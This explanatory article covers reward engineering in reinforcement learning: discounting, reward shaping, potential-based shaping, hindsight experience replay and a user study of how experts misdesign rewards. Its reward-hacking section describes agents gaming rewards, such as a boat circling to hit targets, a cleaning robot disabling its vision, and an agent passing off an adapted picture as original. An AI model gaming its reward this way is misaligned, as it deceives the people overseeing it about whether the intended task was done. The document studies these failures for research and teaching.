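# Reward engineering as a bottleneck in applying reinforcement learning to real tasks

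## What must a person specify before reinforcement learning can start?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and, more recently, language models. The same learning code can train a robot arm to stack blocks or to open a door. The difference lies mostly in the reward, which a person has to write for most real tasks. Reward engineering is the work of designing, testing and revising the reward until the trained agent does what its designer intended. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes reward design as a bottleneck for the whole field.

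The robot simulator ManiSkill includes a test task in which a robot arm has to pick up a charger from a table and plug it into a socket. According to ManiSkill's *mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.plug_charger*, the charger and the socket start each attempt at random positions and angles, and the attempt succeeds when the charger is in the socket. (The prose description on the same page is of a different task, fitting loose shapes into a board, but this doesn't affect an ordinary agent, which learns from the code.) Several laboratories have also trained real arms on similar tasks, such as inserting USB plugs.

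### States, actions and returns

Time is divided into steps. The state is the situation at one step: the positions and orientations of the gripper, the charger and the socket. Often the agent receives only part of this information, such as a camera image, which researchers call an observation. An action is what the agent does in one step, such as moving the gripper a few millimetres to the left. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The reward function is the formula or program that gives the agent a number at each step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit.

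The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A small change in $\gamma$ can greatly change how much a late reward is worth. Suppose the arm receives a reward of 1 when the charger goes in and nothing otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reward is worth 0.61 at the start of the episode if it comes at step 50, and 0.13 if it comes at step 200. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the figures are 0.005 and less than a billionth.

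Three algorithms come up again and again in this field. Q-learning estimates the return that the agent can expect from each action in each state, and after every step moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b)\,]$$

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the policy directly. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and Q-values together, reuses old experience, and favours policies with some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. All three have hyperparameters, which are settings that the designer fixes before training, such as the learning rate $\alpha$ in the formula above or the discount factor.

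### The reward and the measure of success

A designer also needs a way to judge the finished behaviour, and this task metric may differ from the reward function. For the simulated charger, the metric is a yes-or-no test. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the environment code, which counts an attempt as a success if the charger ends up within 5 millimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its proper place in the socket.

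The reward function in the same appendix, a first draft written by a language model, is quite different. It adds up eight terms, each between 0 and 1 before weighting. Three reward the arm for bringing the gripper to the charger at the right position, height and angle (weights 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5). A fourth rewards grasping the charger (1.5). Once the arm has a grip, three more reward closeness to the socket (2.0), alignment with it (1.0) and holding the charger steadily (0.5). The last term rewards success (8.0). Adding rewards for intermediate behaviour to make learning faster is called reward shaping.

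Nothing about plugging something in dictates one particular reward. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, trained a real arm to insert connectors and tried three. The simplest paid 1 when a USB plug made electrical contact and 0 otherwise. Another compared the current camera image, pixel by pixel, with a picture of the finished insertion. For the third they wrote a formula by hand:

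$$r_t = -\alpha\,\lVert x_t - x^*\rVert_1 - \frac{\beta}{\lVert x_t - x^*\rVert_2 + \varepsilon} - \varphi f_z$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the gripper, $x^*$ the target, $f_z$ the vertical force, and $\varepsilon$ a very small number that prevents division by zero. They set $\alpha$ to 100, $\beta$ to 0.002 and $\varphi$ to 0.1. The first term penalises distance. The last penalises pressing, until the plug is in, when its sign flips and pressing earns reward. The middle term only matters close to the target, and as printed its minus sign would punish the arm for covering the last few millimetres. That is probably a misprint, since arms trained on this reward, with help from a hand-written controller, did insert their connectors. But someone had to choose every one of those signs and constants, and the electrical signal needed none of them.

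Even when the metric can be measured, a different reward may train the agent better. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this in a simulated grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Their agent gained a point of fitness (the metric) for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The most obvious candidates, which reward the agent for not being hungry and give zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry alone, so it penalised thirst, which the metric ignores. Performance peaked at this gap of 0.04, and rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive produced agents that were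 seldom thirsty but did not eat enough. With unlimited time, Q-learning should in principle also find good behaviour from the fitness-based reward, but these agents lived for only 75,000 steps, so the thirst penalty helped mainly by speeding up learning.

Singh and colleagues called the winner the optimal reward function, and they scored an agent's whole history of learning, averaged over many environments. Later work usually scores only the trained policy. In the version that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adapted from this line of work, the reward design problem is to find

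$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A(R))$$

$R$ is a candidate reward function. $A$ is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. $F$ scores that policy on the task metric.

Two things follow from the formula. A reward function is good or bad only relative to a training procedure, so a change to the algorithm or its settings can turn a good reward into a poor one. And in general the only way to find out how good a candidate is, is to run $A$, which means training an agent from start to finish. Lee and colleagues' automated search on the ManiSkill tasks tried four candidates in each of five rounds, and trained on each for 50 million steps. That is 20 training runs and a billion steps for one search. A simulator running 2,048 copies of the task at once can manage this. A single real arm taking ten actions a second, roughly the speed of the one that Schoettler and colleagues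 used, would need 58 days for just one of the 20 runs. (Real-robot experiments get by with far fewer steps, but they also test far fewer rewards.)

### What the designer supplies for the charger

The reward is only one entry on the list. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) describes a task mainly by its observations, its actions and its reward. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which also deals with inserting connectors, adds the reset mechanism. Written out in full for the charger, the list is longer:

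- Observations: a simulator can give the agent the exact positions of the gripper, charger and socket. Schoettler and colleagues' real arm had to work from its own coordinates and the vertical force, or from a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.
- Actions: these might be small movements of the gripper or, as in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a desired velocity and rotation. The designer can also shrink the problem. Some versions in *SHaRe-RL* learn only the final insertion, while the baselines must control all six directions of movement and rotation.
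- The reward function.
- Termination: the designer decides when an episode ends and who or what declares success. The simulated charger task allows 200 steps, and ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks* describes such limits as "generally tuned for RL workflows". For a real plug, *Event2Reward* (2026) allows 190 steps and leaves the verdict to a human operator.
- Resets: after each attempt something has to put the charger back. The plug in *Event2Reward* starts in the gripper, so that arm never learns to pick it up. Schoettler and colleagues started their arm 5 centimetres above the socket, and replaced the USB adapter from time to time because wear made it smoother and the task easier.
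- The discount factor.
- The learning algorithm: Lee and colleagues used SAC, Ma and colleagues PPO.
- The neural network, meaning its size and its internal layout.
- All the remaining settings, such as the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the number of simulated copies.

Starting with the plug already in the gripper is an example of environment shaping, which is any manual change to the training environment that makes learning easier.

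These choices interact, which is a large part of why the work is hard. Under the eight-term reward, an arm that holds the charger perfectly aligned, one centimetre short of the socket, receives about 6.4 per step. Plugging it in raises the total for that step to at most 14.8. If the episode always runs to step 200, the arm does best to plug the charger in early and receive 14.8 on every remaining step. If the episode ends on success, with the same reward function, three steps of hovering earn more reward than plugging in at once, and the arm gets the highest return by hovering until the last moment. A designer who set the termination rule and the reward function separately could easily miss this.

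### Where the term comes from

The phrase "reward engineering" goes back to Daniel Dewey, whose paper *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* is listed among the papers for AAAI's 2014 symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, credits Dewey in Arbital's *Reward engineering* and applies the term loosely to methods that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient, learned substitute. Later usage is more practical. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) uses "reward shaping" only for adding supplementary rewards, while "reward engineering" also covers writing a reward function from scratch or having another algorithm design it.

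Christiano also stated the problem more precisely. Suppose an agent produces a record of its behaviour in each episode, and an overseer who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions can help score it. How should the scoring work so that the agent's best strategy is to behave well? He described three approaches.

In direct supervision, the overseer looks at the record and judges how good it is, or which of two records is better. A reward model is a network that learns to predict these judgements and then supplies the reward. However, the agent may have information about its own action that the overseer lacks. In Christiano's example, an agent is supposed to draw an original picture but instead adapts an existing one. The agent only had to look at one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to catch it.

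In imitation learning, the overseer performs the task and the agent gets reward for behavior that looks the same. This fails when the agent is less capable than the overseer. For example, a skilled builder stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99 times out of 100, but a clumsy agent that copies the speed knocks its tower down every time. The agent would do better to go slowly, but the builder never demonstrates that.

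Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from the overseer's behaviour, but it tries to infer the overseer's reward function and then trains the agent on it. However, good behaviour reveals little about bad situations. Watching someone who always plugs in the charger cleanly doesn't show whether a scratched socket is worse than a slow insertion. The inferred reward also does the job that the overseer does in direct supervision, and has the same weaknesses. Christiano thought this second problem was more serious and, unless someone found a way around it, considered direct supervision more promising than inverse reinforcement learning.

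### Reward hacking

All three approaches are meant to prevent what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls reward hacking, where the agent finds an easy way to score highly on the reward without doing what the designer intended. The paper's hypothetical example is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. The arm that hovers in front of the socket would be another example.

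OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

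The learning algorithm worked properly here, and the reward would have given a better one no incentive to finish the race either. The points were a reasonable measure for human players, who mostly try to finish. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind and check that it leads to the right behaviour there. The agent should therefore, they argue, treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and act cautiously in situations the designer did not foresee. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does neither, so the designer has to anticipate problems like the lagoon when writing the reward.

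## Why not simply reward success?

The hovering arm and the circling boat both exploited rewards given for something other than success. A designer could avoid this by giving a reward of 1 when the charger is in the socket and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward, as opposed to a dense reward, which gives graded feedback at most steps. A sparse reward is usually correct because it is the task metric, but an untrained agent may never receive it.

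Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence of choices succeeds. An agent that chooses at random gets all 20 right with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every reward is zero and the Q-learning update leaves every estimate at zero, so even 500,000 failed attempts do not improve the agent's choices. A robot making ten choices a second would need about 24 days for a million attempts. With 40 choices, the first success would take about 140,000 years.

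Even the first success teaches Q-learning little, because it raises the value of only the final choice. The earlier choices led to states that still had an estimated value of zero. Unless the agent replays old experience, it has to get the first 19 choices right again before the second-to-last one gains any value, and so on back to the start. The whole process takes about two million attempts. If the agent instead received a signal after every choice, it would make at most 20 mistakes.

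These figures depend heavily on the agent's initial skill. If it makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts, and a sparse reward works well. Many pretrained language models start out good enough for this. Starting the arm 5 centimetres above the socket, as Schoettler and colleagues did, also helps because it reduces the number of choices.

Better exploration also helps. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) notes that purely random exploration needs exponentially many samples, while the number needed by smarter strategies typically grows only polynomially with the number of states. But in the worst case, even the best general strategy must visit every state at least once. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent flips one bit per step in a row of bits and receives −1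 until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so keeping track of visited states helps very little. In the paper's experiment, DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

### How a bonus for progress goes wrong

The natural remedy is to reward progress. Take a corridor where reaching the far end pays 10 and ends the episode. To help the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping back. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that starts ten steps away and walks straight to the goal earns about 18.7, of which 9.6 comes from the bonuses. An agent that paces to and fro forever earns 1 on every second step:

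$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50$$

So a good learning algorithm will learn to pace. Limiting episodes to 200 steps only lowers pacing's return from 50 to about 44. The designer could make finishing the better choice by raising the goal reward above about 49, but this threshold depends on the discount factor and rises to about 499 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

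*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that bonuses the agent can collect at every step may favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate in this way, but it can still change which behaviour is best.

### Potential-based shaping

Charging the agent for each step back would stop the pacing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how large the charge should be. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward on top of the task reward:

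$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that, for any $\Phi$, a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof is short. Add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential appears twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If $\Phi$ is zero in every state where an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The same holds for a task that never ends, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then shrinks to zero. The agent can't influence its starting state $s_0$, so the extra reward adds the same constant to every policy's return and can't change which policy is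 best.

In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the goal. An agent ten steps away now earns 1.09 for a step forward and loses 0.9 if it then steps back. Its discounted extra rewards add up to 10 whether it paces forever, stands still (earning 0.1 per step), or walks straight to the goal, but only the agent that walks to the goal also gets the goal reward.

The condition about endings is easy to violate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites a 2017 result by Grześ that ignoring it changes the solution the agent converges to. Suppose the charger episode stops at step 200 while $\Phi$ still equals minus the distance to the socket. The leftover term then favours ending near the socket, and an arm could do better by waiting there than by risking an insertion that might knock the charger away. Setting $\Phi$ to zero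 at the end removes this incentive, but if dropping the charger also ends the episode, the potential jumps from a negative number to zero and the arm receives a positive reward when it fails. The shaping rewards still add up to the same total under every policy, as the theorem requires, but early in training this positive reward could easily mislead the agent.

The argument also covers imperfect policies, which matters because trained policies are rarely optimal. As Klassen points out, shaping lowers the value of a state by $\Phi(s)$ under every policy. A policy that falls slightly short of the best one on the shaped reward therefore falls short by the same amount on the original.

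Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, the only other safe changes are multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant and adding a constant to it. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with the half of the theorem that guarantees safety, as early as 1975. They add that the converse relies on an assumption about which state transitions are possible, and that later work weakened this assumption.

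### Who supplies the potential?

The theorem holds for every $\Phi$, including useless ones. If the potential rises towards the wrong end of the corridor, the best policy is still to walk to the goal, but the agent may take far longer to find it. Bahrpeyma stresses that these results show shaping is safe, but not that it helps.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, which gives the best policy's expected return from each state. With $\Phi = V^*$, the shaped value of every state is zero. The right action keeps it at zero and every mistake is penalized immediately, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew $V^*$ would have more or less solved the task already. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which covers training on proofs that a computer can check, describes a potential based on the true value function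 but treats it only as a model of good feedback, because nobody has access to that function.

Designers have to use estimates. Klassen describes two that Ng and colleagues tested on grids. In the simpler grid, each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so they used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In the other, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, so the potential had to reflect how many flags it had collected and roughly how many steps the whole task needed. For a robot arm, *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* suggests minus the distance to the target object. That would get the gripper to the charger, but it ignores the grip, the socket and the angle of the plug. A designer who added terms for these would soon have to weigh them against each other, much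 as in the eight-term reward, but bad weights would only slow learning down.

A potential also does the same work as a good initial guess. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping, but starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. The size of each update depends on the error term in brackets. For the shaped agent this is

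$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

For the other agent, $\Phi(s')$ and $\Phi(s)$ are already inside the Q-values, so the error is the same. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. Most agents choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, so the two behave identically. The proof covers only Q-values stored in a table, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it applies to neural networks.

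Shaping can therefore slow learning. Wiewiora notes that an agent may need exponential time to find the goal if its initial values are below the true ones, whereas high initial values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic tasks. Adding a constant to $\Phi$ doesn't affect the theorem, but it raises or lowers these initial values. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift improved learning with neural networks.

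### How much can shaping save?

Gupta and colleagues offer one of the few analyses of how much reward shaping reduces the experience an agent needs. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that encourages exploration by adding a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and gave it a guess $\tilde V$ at the optimal value of each state. The guess can be quite wrong, but some single factor $\beta \ge 1$ must make $\beta\tilde V$ at least as large as the true value in every state.

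The modified algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the guess $\tilde V$, so the agent explores less in states that look poor. It also caps the estimated value of each state at $\beta\tilde V$. If an action looks worse than the best alternative even under this generous cap, the agent soon stops taking it and stops visiting states that it can reach only through such actions.

Their measure is regret, the total shortfall compared with the optimal policy over $T$ episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of their upper bound is

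$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\tilde V^{\max}$ is the highest guess, and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states that the guess fails to rule out. Without shaping, all the states count. For example, if the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the guess shows which side the goal is on, half of the states drop out. According to the bound, the agent then needs about half as many episodes to reach a given average shortfall. In other tasks, they argue, the remaining states could be fewer by orders of magnitude.

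The formula also has $\beta\tilde V^{\max}$ where the standard bound they compare it with has a second factor of $H$. If an episode lasts 200 steps and pays 1 at most once, that is a large reduction. (Most of it needs no real shaping, though. Simply telling the algorithm that no state is worth more than 1 would have the same effect on this factor.)

Their simulations in small mazes are consistent with this. Shaping helped a lot in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and one side was irrelevant, but much less in a corridor with only one way to go. Guesses with a $\beta$ of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, while very large values of $\beta$ hurt, particularly in the corridors, where few paths lead to the goal.

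This is weaker support for everyday reward shaping than it may seem. Gupta and colleagues made each guess by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the experiments test approximately correct values rather than a designer's hunch. Their algorithm uses the guess only to steer exploration and cap the estimates, whereas designers usually add a handmade bonus to the reward and run PPO or SAC. They also say that potential-based shaping is rare in practice and that most designers use bonuses that may change the optimal policy.

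### Potentials that change during training

If nobody can write a good potential in advance, the agent or its designer could improve it along the way. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives this. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential at step $t$, the extra reward becomes

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The sum cancels as before, because the potential on arrival at a state is also the one on departure, and only $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ remains.

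Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update stored rewards in algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC. If the program recalculates only the arrival term, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recalculates both terms with the latest potential, the reward has the original 1999 form at that moment. The agent then faces a series of slightly different learning problems that share the same best policies. The theorem doesn't cover whether the agent learns them stably.

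Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use this freedom to avoid writing a potential by hand. After some unguided exploration, their program picks random pairs of images from the agent's experience. A small vision-language model (one that takes images and text) judges which image is closer to a goal a person described in a sentence. A neural network learns to predict these judgements, and its output, mapped to the range 0 to 0.9, becomes the potential. The program then recalculates the stored rewards, trains the agent further and collects new images.

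The potential has an upper limit of 0.9 because it must be zero once the episode ends. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives the task reward of 1 but loses the potential of the previous state, so the limit leaves it with at least 0.1.

Earlier work used such a network directly as the reward, in which case wrong judgements can make the wrong behaviour optimal. When the same network is used as a potential, wrong judgements can only slow the agent's learning. Müller and Kudenko can therefore use a cheap, less accurate model, and they report that it still sped up learning on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen. They still had some design work to do, because the kitchen scenes were harder to judge and they had to add a description of the task to the model's instructions.

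A teacher could also adapt the reward to whatever the agent currently does badly. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) presents such a method, but the teacher must already know the optimal policy, which is the same difficulty as with $V^*$. Another method in the thesis needs no teacher because the agent designs its own rewards from what it learns while exploring.

Novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, also change during training, and they are generally not potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes experiments by Forbes and colleagues on sparse grid tasks in which uncorrected bonuses led agents to worse policies. Their early corrections cancel the bonuses by the end of the episode. A 2025 version uses the agent's value estimates to check that the bonus never makes a worse action look better. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with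 very rare rewards, this version kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus.

### Treating failures as successes

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the sparse reward and changes the goal. Suppose an agent tries to push a box to point A and the box ends up at point B. The episode contains no useful reward for reaching A, but it would have been a success if the goal had been B. The program stores the episode twice, once with each goal, and recalculates the rewards for the second copy. The policy receives the goal as an input, so learning to reach B can help it reach A later. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use experience from a different policy, as Q-learning can, and a way to determine which goal any given state satisfies.

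With this addition, DQN solved the bit-flipping task with up to 50 bits instead of 13. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was within a set distance of its target. Their algorithm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Adding a novelty bonus without relabelling helped only with sliding, and only a little. On a real arm, the policy for picking up the box succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after they retrained it with noise in its observations.

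They also replaced the sparse reward with several simple ones based on the distance between object and target. The arm then failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. One reason they suggest is that such a reward penalises the arm for moving the box the wrong way, and in some runs it learned not to touch the box at all. This result is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which covers adding a potential difference to the task reward, not replacing that reward. But it shows that a dense reward that seems reasonable can do very badly. They wrote that designing a good one takes a lot of knowledge of the task and may sometimes be little easier than writing the behaviour itself.

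Relabelling does not remove all the design work either. In the experiments on picking up the box, half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, although placing some of the targets on the table was later found to work instead. The method also suits some goals better than others. It could teach an arm to carry the charger to many places, but probably not to complete the last few millimetres of the insertion, because an arm that has never inserted the charger has no episodes that end inside the socket.

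Someone also has to decide how many relabelled copies to store. In the 2017 experiments, four or eight per original worked best, and more than eight made the results worse. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found much the same when they added relabelling to AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves. This ratio had the strongest effect of the settings they varied. The agent struggled to learn from the sparse reward when it had too few relabelled examples, but too many made it forget earlier experience and become less stable.

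## How often do experts write the wrong reward?

Potential-based shaping protects designers from changing the task by accident, but few use it. Most write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from company research divisions and universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Most questions allowed several answers. Fifteen practitioners had started from a reward that someone else had written, and 18 had judged their reward by watching the trained agent. Seven had caught the agent exploiting a loophole, and only four had seen no poor behaviour after training.

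The survey shows how people work, but not how often they end up with a wrong reward. To measure that, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a task with a known correct answer.

### The Hungry Thirsty study

The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used in 2009. This version has 16 squares, with walls between some of them. The food and water are in corners chosen at random each time someone trains a new agent. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. It relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step. The metric is again the number of steps without hunger.

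A reward for this task consists of four numbers: one for being hungry and thirsty, one for being only hungry, one for being only thirsty, and one for being neither. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the metric, giving the agent 1 when it is not hungry and 0 when it is. Participants also chose the algorithm and its hyperparameters, and every available algorithm could learn from this reward.

The group consisted of one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had 55 minutes to train at least three agents while thinking aloud, and then submitted a final configuration. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent scored in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled on a grid of 36 squares, so Booth and colleagues switched to the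 smaller one for the other 18.

The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward by value iteration, a planning method that works directly from the rules of the task, so a failure to learn could not affect the result. They then compared that policy's score on the metric with the score of the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have learned the wrong behaviour from it.

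### Why ranking the states goes wrong

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state seemed. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and being both hungry and thirsty was worst, and so chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues report that, despite this sensible-sounding ranking, the best policy under the reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

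An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Going to the food is worthwhile only if it earns more than that. Once the agent starts eating, thirst returns after ten steps on average, and the agent then has to walk back to the water.

| Part of the trip | State | Reward per step | Compared with drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | only hungry | 0.3 | 0 |
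| Eating (nine steps on average) | neither | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| The step on which thirst returns | only thirsty | −0.35 | −0.65 |
| Walking back to the water | hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | −1.3 |

Eating therefore gains the agent 9 × 0.7 − 0.65 = 5.65, while each step of the walk back loses 1.3. When the water is nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid, the walk loses 11.7, much more than eating gains. This ignores discounting and the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food, and that risk makes the trip even less attractive. When the water is only three steps away, the trip roughly breaks even. Under [0, 0, 1, 1], drinking earns nothing and the walk back loses nothing, so the trip always increases the agent's total reward.

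The participant's ranking left out how long the agent spends in each state. An agent can stay at the water for all 200 steps, so a small reward for being there adds up to 60.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing it did not always help. One participant pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet the reward that Booth and colleagues list for this person, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives 0.5 for that state. By the same arithmetic, eating gains 4.5 and each step back loses 0.55, so the trip increases total reward at three steps but not at nine. This matches the paper's finding that the reward was valid for neighbouring corners and invalid for opposite ones.

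Other choices had even less reasoning behind them. One participant explained a setting by saying, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important". Half of the participants named a specific error at least once before changing their reward, but some just picked numbers and tried them.

### Unneeded shaping and overfitting

All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, although the task did not require it. This was a reasonable choice. The bonus depended on the agent's total score over all of training, so faster learning raised it, and Booth and colleagues say that shaping lets many algorithms solve this task faster. The participants' mistake was not checking whether shaping had changed the best policy.

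The researchers also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one algorithm that it works poorly with others. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers retrained agents on all of them with three algorithms: PPO, A2C (a simpler relative of PPO) and DDQN (a refinement of DQN). They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three. By this test, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted.

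In the most striking case, a participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the second reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first. In theory, multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly affect how a neural network trains.

The 68% figure depends on a lenient test for overfitting. A gap of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only four extra steps without hunger per episode, and a participant with four rewards and three algorithms had many chances to fail. When the researchers averaged over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. The researchers had asked participants for one good combination of reward and algorithm, so fitting one to the other was part of the task. Such fitting becomes a problem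 when someone reuses the reward with a different algorithm, or uses it to compare algorithms, because the comparison favours the one the reward was tuned for. Booth and colleagues' computational experiments found the same sensitivity to the algorithm across thousands of rewards.

### Does this hold outside one small grid?

The study covers one toy task in one-hour sessions, and most of the participants it counts as experts were students. The food and water are in opposite corners in a third of the layouts, and most rewards failed in those layouts. A participant who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing one. Given a week, a participant would probably have noticed an agent that never eats.

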